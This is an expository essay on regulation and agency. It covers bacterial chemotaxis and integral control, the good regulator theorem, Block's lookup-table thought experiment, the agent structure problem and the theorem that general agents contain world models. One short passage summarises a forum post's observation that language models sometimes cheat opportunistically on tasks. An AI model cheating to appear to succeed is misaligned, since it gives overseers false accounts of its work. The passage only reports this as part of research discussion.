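The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving towards the source. If the concentration jumps and then stays at the new level, the cell at first almost stops tumbling, but within minutes it returns to its previous rate. This recovery, which biologists call adaptation, keeps the cell sensitive to further changes over a wide range of concentrations.

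The cell's receptors can be active or inactive, and active receptors send a signal that causes tumbling. Attractant makes the receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. For the tumbling rate to return exactly to its baseline, the extra tags must cancel the effect of the attractant. Earlier theories assumed that the reaction rates had just the right values for this to happen.

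Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't need such fine-tuning. In its simplest form, CheR works at a constant rate, V_R, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. If A is the total activity, the number of tagged receptors changes at the rate

V_R − V_B × A / (K_b + A)

where V_B is CheB's maximum rate and K_b is a constant that measures how readily it binds to active receptors. Setting this to zero gives a baseline activity of K_b × V_R / (V_B − V_R). The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the formula.

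For example, let V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K_b = 10, so that the baseline is 5. If attractant lowers the activity to 2, CheB removes tags at a rate of 3 × 2/12 = 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Tags build up until the activity is back at 5, whatever the new attractant concentration is. If V_R were 1.5 instead, the baseline would be 10, and the activity would return exactly to that value.

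Barkai and Leibler simulated a fuller version of the network and randomly altered its reaction rates and enzyme concentrations, producing 6,157 variants. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the variants still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. They could also change most of the reaction rates one at a time by several orders of magnitude and still get near-perfect adaptation. But adaptation time varied widely. This would explain an older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in their tumbling rates and adaptation times but still adapt precisely.

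In 1999, Alon, Leibler and two co-workers tested these predictions in living cells. They exposed bacteria to a high concentration of aspartate and filmed them to measure how often they tumbled. They measured precision as the final tumbling rate of unexposed cells divided by that of exposed cells, which is 1 for perfect adaptation. For normal cells, the ratio was 0.98 ± 0.05.

The experimenters then removed the gene for CheR and put it back in a form whose output they could control. Cells with no CheR did not tumble at all. As the level of CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times normal, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute, and the steady tumbling rate rose about threefold. Adaptation remained precise within experimental error throughout, even at about 50 times the normal level.

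They also tested a rival explanation. Active receptors make CheB work faster by attaching a phosphate group to it, and many researchers had thought this feedback made adaptation exact. But bacteria whose CheB lacked the part needed for this feedback still adapted exactly. Watching normal cells return to their baseline could not have ruled out this explanation.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral control. Tags build up at a rate that depends only on how far the activity is from its baseline, so the number of tags is a running total of past errors, like the stored action in the table. Yi and colleagues argue that some form of integral control is necessary for perfect adaptation that survives changes in the cell's chemistry. A cell with finely tuned reaction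 rates could also adapt perfectly, like the controller with an outdoor sensor, but it would stop adapting perfectly if an experimenter multiplied the amount of one of its enzymes by six.

Many mechanisms could meet this requirement. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes a general design in which the output drives the production of a molecule that the cell breaks down at a rate independent of its amount. If breakdown sped up as the molecule accumulated, its level would gradually lose its record of past errors. The behavioural evidence therefore supports a claim about what the cell does with its errors, but identifying the methyl groups required biochemistry.

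The evidence also has limits. In *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues remark that researchers had generally considered adaptation precise but had made little effort to measure its precision or find out when it fails. In the 1999 experiment, the attractant was the same everywhere, so the cells could not change the concentration they encountered by swimming. In nature they can, which violates the internal model principle's assumption that the environment changes independently of the system.

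A cell swimming towards food meets a concentration that keeps rising. Like the accumulating controller when the weather effect grows steadily, it may never catch up, so its activity stays below the baseline and it keeps tumbling less. This error would be a fault in a thermostat, but it helps the bacterium find food. Dufour, Fu and colleagues point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2014) that a cell's own movements can hold its sensors away from their resting state in this way.

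### From regulation to beliefs

The methyl groups carry information about the cell's surroundings, and one might call this information a belief. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth observes that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but that the models they write down are simple dynamical systems. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect the two descriptions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by proving that anyone can interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change sensibly as it receives new information.

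The setup is the usual loop of action and observation, in which the agent and the environment each have a changing state, but everything is deterministic.

A simple thermostat with two states, "on" and "off", illustrates the construction. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. If the new temperature is 20 or below, the sensor reads "cold" and the thermostat's next state is "on". If it is 21 or above, the sensor reads "warm" and the next state is "off".

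An observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. Here it could be every combination with a temperature from 19 to 22 degrees. The good set can also concern the agent's own state, as when an animal regulates its body temperature, and the theorem still yields beliefs about the environment.

The observer then looks for a regulating set. This is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. The whole good set won't do, because if the thermostat is on at 22 degrees, the next temperature is 23. If it is off at 19, the next is 18. The other six combinations form a regulating set:

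- on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees
- off at 20, 21 or 22 degrees

Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if such a set exists. Success therefore depends on the starting point, since the thermostat fails if it begins in the wrong state.

The belief map comes directly from the regulating set. For each agent state x, it collects the environment states y that the regulating set, R, pairs with x:

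ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, as believing that the room is at 20, 21 or 22.

These beliefs must change as those of a careful reasoner would. A reasoner who starts with one of them, knows what the heater did and sees the sensor reading could draw the following conclusions:

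| Thermostat's state | Belief before | After the reading "cold" | After the reading "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | 20 | 21 or 22 |
| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | 19 or 20 | 21 |

After "cold" the thermostat is on, and the belief that goes with "on" includes everything in the "cold" column. The belief that goes with "off" likewise includes everything in the "warm" column. The attributed beliefs are sometimes vaguer than they need to be, but they never exclude a temperature that the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues permit this as a kind of forgetting.

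According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set R, if and only if an observer can interpret it as having these beliefs and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal will continue to be met. This holds because each condition on R is equivalent to a condition on the beliefs. The system never leaves R exactly when the beliefs update consistently. R is non-empty exactly when some environment state satisfies the belief of at least one agent state. R lies inside the good set exactly when the agent, in every state, believes that its goal is met.

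Unlike the internal model principle, the theorem doesn't require the agent to observe its environment fully. It also needs no assumption about simplicity, so it applies to every good regulator, while Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to some.

### The doorstop and the detective

A theorem about every good regulator also applies to a doorstop, which keeps a door where people want it. The doorstop has only one state, existing, so it can have only one belief, which is that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the regulating set. This belief updates consistently because the system never leaves that set. The environment and the set may both be complicated, but the doorstop's state doesn't vary with either.

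Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. If a witness gives one of four suspects an alibi, the detective's state changes, and the belief that goes with the new state leaves that suspect out. The detective's success depends on such changes. Many other agents rely partly on their own changing states and partly on how their surroundings behave.

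This explains how simple robots and organisms can do their tasks with no apparent model and still satisfy the theorem. It also undermines Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by modelling the system they want to regulate, since someone who needs a door held open should not begin by modelling the door.

### How much the observer decides

Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses, among other things, where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. In their view, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. They see this as a formal relative of Dennett's intentional stance.

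The thermostat's combinations "on at 20 degrees" and "off at 21 degrees" also form a regulating set, because each leads to the other. An observer who chose this set would say the thermostat is certain of the exact temperature in both states, while one who chose the larger set would say it has only a rough idea. Both interpretations are valid for the same device in the same room, so there is no fact about how precise the thermostat's beliefs are.

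But the observer can't choose just any interpretation. Suppose we treated the thermostat like the doorstop and gave it the same belief in both states. The regulating set would then pair "on" with the highest temperature in that belief, and at the next step the room would be 1 degree warmer than the belief allows. No trivial interpretation exists as long as the good set runs from 19 to 22 degrees. If the walls alone kept the room within that range, however, the belief "between 19 and 22" would suit both states, and a trivial interpretation would exist. Whether an agent's success requires its states to track the environment can thus be a fact about the agent and environment together, even though the details of its beliefs are not.

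The role of the observer also limits what the theorem can explain. Because the theorem makes success equivalent to having suitable beliefs, saying that the thermostat succeeds because it has such beliefs only restates that it succeeds. An observer who has only a record of room temperatures cannot work out the belief map, which requires knowing the thermostat's internal states and how they change. That observer can conclude from the thermostat's success only that some interpretation exists, and one exists for the doorstop too.

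Integral control is a more useful answer because it lets us predict what will happen if someone alters the regulator. Two biologists might attribute different goals to *E. coli*. A cell swimming up a gradient is failing if its goal is to keep receptor activity at its baseline, but succeeding if its goal is to reach food, and the beliefs attributed to it will differ too. Virgo and colleagues suggest that biologists might settle such disagreements by giving priority to the organism's survival. But both biologists should expect faster adaptation if they raise the level of CheR, because that result depends on the cell's chemistry and not on the goal they attribute to it.

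## A lookup table that behaves intelligently

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine designed to show that something could talk sensibly on every subject without being intelligent. Conversation seems to require far more internal structure than holding a door, which a doorstop can do with nothing inside it that varies.

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be prejudiced or gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore first removed the judge's verdict from the definition, equating conversational intelligence with the capacity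 to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this definition ignores internal structure.

### Block's machine

Two parties could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

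If the programmers have done their job, the machine satisfies the definition. Block says it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and stored it as the reply to that exact conversation. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

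Psychologism allows intelligent beings to work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He would still count them as intelligent, because he excludes only certain kinds of process, such as his machine's. He also thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, not just its makers'.

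In another of his examples, a player named Jones faces two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until someone notices that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Learning where the moves come from changes our opinion of Jones, even though the moves are the same.

### The size of the table

Suppose the judge can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The table then has to cover 1,000^30 = 10^90 complete histories. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion replies.

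More realistic counts are far larger. Block considers a conversation of 100 sentences. Yudkowsky, in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, counts exchanges of twenty remarks, each made of ten words from the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 85 words a turn.

| Estimate | Choices per remark | Remarks counted | Size |
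|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10^3 | 30 | 10^90 |
| *GAZP vs. GLUT* | 2 × 10^29 | 20 | 7.6 × 10^585 |
| Block | 10^15 | 100 | 10^1,500 |
| McDermott | 3.3 × 10^367 | about 50 | about 10^17,500 |

(McDermott's total is rough, since 50 full turns would give more than 10^18,000.)

Block accepts that the machine may be physically impossible but denies that this matters, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, nobody would need a better definition to reject it. He adds that the obstacle is physical rather than psychological. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

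McDermott reports a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. In their view, he needed only the claim that a machine that does well in the test thinks. That claim has to be true only in the actual world, where no machine could do well by looking up whole conversations.

Both sides seem right about different questions. Block's machine refutes the definition, but it gives us little reason to doubt a real conversational partner, because no real thing could be such a table. So an hour of varied, sensible talk is evidence about a speaker's internal structure, as long as we also know roughly how big the speaker is. We can infer that the speaker generates many of its replies from something much smaller than a list of them.

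Block suggests that tricks might shrink the table to a feasible size, for instance by letting Aunt Bertha get bored and ramble. McDermott objects that such tricks are just programming. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine to recall the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name. Putting the name in a storage slot would let one branch handle them all, but the machine would then be doing more than looking up replies.

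### Whose skill it is

McDermott's main argument is that even the full table might be intelligent. He starts with a hypothetical program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately. It reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs, replies and repeats. With unlimited space, a programmer could add a separate branch for each possible first remark. Within a branch the remark is known, so the programmer can work out the reply in advance and store it. The programmer then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. The program then no longer uses its store of beliefs and has become Block's table.

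Software that translates programs into machine code makes similar changes on a small scale to speed them up. McDermott sees no plausible point in the series at which the program would stop being intelligent. He argues that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

Something could still be lost along the way, even if there is no sharp point at which it disappears. In McDermott's example, Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. The original program stores this fact once, so changing it to "Fred" would change every later answer about her husband. In the table, "Herb" is part of a huge number of separate entries, and changing one of them affects only one conversation. No judge could detect this difference, but anyone who intervened on the two machines would find it.

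Working out the replies in advance also looks like running the model on every possible conversation, in which case the thinking happened before the judge arrived. *GAZP vs. GLUT* makes a related point about consciousness, using "GLUT" to mean a giant lookup table. Yudkowsky proposes tracing anything improbable back to its source. If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, it is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness only because a conscious person is on the other end. If the table came from a vast bin of random tables, the source is whatever picked it out. If a philosopher stipulates that the right table came out by pure chance, the source is the philosopher, who chose that outcome.

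The argument seems to work at least as well for skill. If one possible reply in ten is sensible, a table filled at random has a one in 10^30 chance of getting through a single 30-turn conversation and a far smaller chance of getting through all of them, so something must have selected the replies. Block agrees that the skill comes from the people who thought of the answers, but he distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio because no signal from the judge ever reaches those people.

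This explains where the competence came from, but the table still has it. Even after its builders have died, it can hold sensible conversations in a stated range of environments. That range includes some tacit conditions. The conversation must end within the hour, and McDermott points out that judges must not compare their conversations. In the version with one stored reply per branch, two judges who typed the same remarks would get identical answers. The stored replies also need timings, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

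### From behaviour to architecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant, roughly, an architecture with a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The good regulator theorem doesn't answer this question, because it restricts only which inputs go with which outputs. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, uses the term "pre-formal conjecture" for the claim that agent-like behaviour probably does imply this architecture.

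A giant lookup table looks like a counterexample to the conjecture. Garrabrant therefore proposed a longer version, in which the architecture may be in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Block's table fits this version because of its programmers. A digger wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus might fit because of natural selection.

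The longer version is more plausible but less useful to someone who has to deal with the table. It implies that a search for good actions happened somewhere, perhaps long ago. But an observer can't work out what the table will do in the 61st minute from knowing that its builders could have thought of an answer.

### Altair's sketch

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, by Alex Altair, sketches a possible theorem about the program itself. The agent structure it describes has three parts: a world model that improves with new observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

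The sketch begins with a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs every policy in every environment. The class of environments has to be diverse, because a simple rule can succeed in a narrow one. Altair's example is always keeping to the left wall of a maze.

In a maze without loops, every wall connects to the outer boundary. A walker that follows the wall goes down one side of each corridor and back along the other until it has visited every cell. Such a maze on a grid of 100 cells has 99 openings between neighbouring cells. The walker goes through each opening at most twice, so it reaches the goal within 198 moves, without a map, a plan or any memory of where it has been.

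If a maze has a ring-shaped corridor around an isolated block of walls, and the goal is in a recess in that block, a walker that follows the outer wall will pass the recess on every circuit without turning into it. The wall-follower therefore loses its perfect score once the class includes such mazes. A walker with a map could notice that it was back where it had started and try the other side. Someone who had only seen both walkers succeed in loop-free mazes could not tell from that record what their success depended on.

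Altair next gives each policy a single performance score across all the environments and discards the policies below a threshold. Without this step the theorem would have to cover every policy, including useless ones, and most policies probably have almost no agent structure. The score could be expected utility, which requires a utility function over the states of the environment and a probability for each environment.

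But a high threshold doesn't rule out lookup tables, since any successful policy has a table that behaves identically. So Altair also caps the policy's description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of rows grows exponentially with time. If a short policy behaves as well as an enormous table, it must compress the table somehow, and Altair hopes that the compression involves agent structure. The cap would not exclude the wall-follower, whose rule is very short, so the sketch needs both the cap and the diverse environments.

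The cap and the threshold both need adjusting. The cap must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, because no policy does well if it is too low. Only finitely many scores are possible in a limited time, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually exclude every policy. Altair instead measures how far a policy falls short of ideal performance.

The last ingredient is a measure of agent structure, s, which might be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem Altair wants would supply a function f such that every remaining policy π satisfies

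s(π) ≥ f(t, g, L)

where t is the running time, g the largest permitted gap from ideal performance and L the cap on length. Someone who knew how long a system had run, how well it had done and how big it was could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must contain. The inequality is trivially true if f is always 0. Ideally, f would approach 1 as the time grows and the gap and the cap shrink.

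Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its objects are undefined. Nobody has specified the environments, the performance measure or, most importantly, s. To define s, someone would have to say what makes one part of a program a world model and another a planner. The theorem might also be false, since some policies could approach perfect performance with no agent structure. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

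*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a more limited result, building on Altair's sketch and on a theorem about general agents. It models policies as machines with a finite number of internal states, sets an upper limit on how robust an "unstructured" policy can be, and proves that the machines of all policies above that limit share a structural feature.

Altair's cap raises a problem that Block had discussed. Block considered defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which would exclude his machine. He replied that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns internal processing. A cap on description length also goes beyond a black-box description, but only slightly, since an outside observer can often work out a limit on how much a brain or a computer could store.

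### Inputs nobody has tried

*Behavior versus structure* argues that structure matters because agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not extend to others, while agent-like structure guarantees that it does. It illustrates the distinction with quicksort and bubble sort, which sort any list into the same order by different methods. Timing them can still reveal the difference from outside. For 1,000 items in random order, simple bubble sort makes about 500,000 comparisons and quicksort typically about 11,000.

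The first half of the claim is clearly right, and the wall-follower is an example. The second half needs a qualification. KataGo, with its network and search, comes close to the structure Altair describes, yet it lost most of its games against the ring-building adversary even at ten million visits per move. It still behaved like an agent in that it kept trying to win, but its skill did not carry over. So knowing that a system plans may let us predict what it will aim at in new situations, but to predict whether it will succeed, we also need to know where its model is wrong.

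Knowing the structure also doesn't help predict outputs if the record already covers every input. Aunt Bertha and a perfect table of her replies would respond identically to anything a judge could type in an hour, so knowing their structure would not improve a forecast of their replies during that hour. It would help predict what happens afterwards, or after damage to the machine. In practice almost every record is partial, which is why the argument from new inputs matters so much.

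Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject behaviour as a sufficient test of agency, arguing that people who infer agency from behaviour alone end up equating the two. They also point out that the best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and that a brain needs a working body to act. These cases show that one record in one environment can mislead, but more hands of poker would reveal the better player. Block's machine is a stronger case against a behavioural test because more conversation within the hour would reveal nothing.

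Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. The output of a Class I system depends only on the current input. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change as a result of their own activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class is not enough. Block's machine keeps track of the conversation but never alters its table, so it would presumably belong to Class II and would not count as an agent under this proposal.

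Memory is hard to separate from rules. A neural network that learns belongs to Class III if its changing connection strengths count as part of its rules, but to Class II if they count as memory, because the procedure that updates them is then a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues run into a similar problem with thermostats, listing "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A system's class seems to depend partly on how an observer chooses to describe its internal structure.

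### Language models as lookup tables

Some sceptics think large language models match statistical patterns without any grasp of what lies behind them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that, on this view, the models are real-world approximations of a "Blockhead", the philosophers' nickname for Block's machine. They can't literally be Blockheads, because in a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters, each parameter would have to account for 10^78 of the 10^90 histories in the example above.

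A forum post of March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, proposes a less literal version of the lookup table. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would pursue their goals ruthlessly. Current models mostly don't, and they seem to be capable without an obvious agent structure. The post suggests that a model contains an enormous number of small circuits, each of which computes something in a few steps. The circuits share the same neurons, correct errors and can pass results to one another. Another quick, shallow computation selects the circuits that suit the problem.

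The author finds some support for this in how models work on problems. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to design a new one. When they cheat, they seem to do so opportunistically rather than as part of a larger plan. The author also speculates that each circuit is simple enough for training to make it behave as developers intend. Making a model safe would then mean finding and removing the bad circuits. The author guesses that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough safety training to check nearly every one.

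Commenters objected more to these conclusions than to the basic picture. One pointed out that logic gates are also shallow circuits, and that people can build any program from them. Another drew a comparison to the human brain, where fairly crude mechanisms produce individual thoughts that together achieve impressive things. If they are right, we can infer little about the whole from knowing that every part is simple and harmless.

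Another dispute is over how much information passes between steps. The post treats the words a model writes as a bottleneck because each carries only about ten bits. A commenter replied that the model can also read its own internal states from earlier positions, as long as they come from earlier layers, so far more than ten bits gets through. The author conceded that the post's conclusions were more speculative than its model, and had not yet worked out how long chains of written reasoning affect the argument.

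The name "lookup table" may also mislead. A circuit that adds two numbers can handle many inputs that never appeared in training. In this respect it resembles McDermott's storage slot for the judge's name more than a row in Block's table. A large enough collection of such circuits could include a world model, so the post doesn't really describe an alternative to agent structure until someone says how the circuits fit together.

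*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. For example, chess is much more common than "chmess", a variant with slightly altered rules, so switching from chess to chmess should hurt a model's performance more than a person's. Outsiders can test this by changing the model's environment, without access to its internals.

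Its result would depend on what counts as "sufficiently similar". A model that solves a problem nobody has solved before can't have looked up the solution, so a defender of the theory would have to argue that the methods or steps were familiar enough. The theory can fit any result unless someone measures similarity without first checking whether the model succeeded.

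## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Altair hoped to infer a world model, a planner and a set of values from how well an agent performs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) addressed only the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

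The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without representing their surroundings. Developers have since trained many "model-free" AI systems, which are built without a separate component for predicting the results of actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent trained this way must have learned a world model if it is general enough.

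Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term "world model" loosely, for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as a set of estimates of the probabilities that govern the environment, each with a known bound on its error.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door. When the robot stands in front of the closed door and pushes, the door opens with probability P = 0.3.

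A goal is a sequence of n steps, where n is the goal's depth. Each step requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by either repairing a machine through a fixed series of actions or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent's policy takes both the goal and the history as inputs, so an observer can set different goals and compare the agent's choices.

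The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. The standard allows for difficult environments and assumes nothing about how the agent works, how it learned or whether its preferences are consistent.

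### Finding the switch

To measure P for the stiff door, the observer lets the robot choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or it opens more than k times. The robot must return to the door after every push, which it can always do eventually, and it can't influence whether the door opens. Its only real decision is which goal to pursue, and its first action reveals that decision. For example, the observer might require it to turn left first for "at most k" and right first for "more than k".

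With P = 0.3, the chances of success are:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The better choice switches at k = 3, the median number of openings. An observer who doesn't know P can try each k, see where the robot switches, and estimate P as roughly 3/10. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which matters little when there are many pushes.) With ten pushes the estimate is rough, because the robot switches at 3 for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred pushes it switches at 30, and a much narrower range of values fits.

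A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick an alternative that is as little as half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could choose "at most 2", which has a 38 per cent chance against 62 for the other option, or "more than 3", which has 35 against 65. But it couldn't choose "at most 1" or "more than 4". The switch must come at 2, 3 or 4, so even this robot's choices place P somewhere near 0.3.

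The robot's first action is enough, so the observer never has to watch it push the door. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

Asking these questions requires intervening on the agent's goal, and ordinary observation would rarely answer them. A robot that fetched parts all day might go through the door thousands of times without making a choice that depended on whether P was 0.3 or 0.4.

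### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The opening choice adds one more, so a goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1.

Take P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, which allows 50 pushes. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The square root of 0.5/90 is about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. Other values give:

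| P | δ | n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 |

Making the goals ten times deeper divides the error by about three. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it maintains that rate at depth 1,001, its choices reveal P about as precisely as those of a much better agent at depth 101.

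In the last row, the error of 0.005 is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard at this depth and still estimate poorly how often a one-in-a-thousand accident happens.

### Immediate goals

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model of this kind. Suppose the robot has to open a gate on its next move by pulling one of two levers. It should pull the left lever whether the left and right levers work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent. It needs to know which lever works more often, but not how often either one works.

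Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent always chooses optimally for immediate goals, its choices do not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. They imagine an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with a transition probability of any value from 0 to 1.

The ten pushes are different because the robot has to compare P with a series of thresholds, much as Wentworth's adviser has to serve clients who cancel outings at different chances of rain. This makes the theorem far more informative than Conant and Ashby's, which a window nailed shut can satisfy.

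### A test in a small artificial world

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from what happened, and used those estimates to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each length of experience. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, not to their estimates.

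It used a simpler kind of question, in which the agent chooses between attempting a run of successes and attempting a run of failures. With the stiff door, the chance of one opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. A perfect robot would therefore rather attempt three failures than one opening, but one opening rather than four failures. These two choices already place P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

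The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600 for the agents with the least experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most.

At every depth tested, all the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked on average, as long as the agent's average failure rate was fairly low. As agents became able to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its standard.

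The experiment is good evidence that the method still works when agents break its assumptions. The researchers had given these agents explicit world models, so the results are not evidence that model-free training produces one.

Deeper questions barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, presumably because the agents' own estimates were wrong and the method was recovering those mistakes. Richens and colleagues show more generally that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent performs well by the standards of that model rather than in the real environment.

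### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

When an agent chooses partly at random, the observer looks for the k at which it becomes more likely to choose the other alternative. This requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a fair coin at every either-or choice would succeed half the time, and so at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about P. Random choice also weakens the guarantee. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

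The stranger result, for hidden states, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require clever navigation. A robot that wanders and pushes at random will eventually push the stiff door ten times, and there is no penalty for taking a million steps. The robot needs knowledge only for its first choice, between "at most k" and "more than k", and could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had.

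The theorem depends on the goals referring to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked the same to it, the agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. Applying it to a real agent with limited senses therefore requires checking what the agent's goals refer to and how much time it has.

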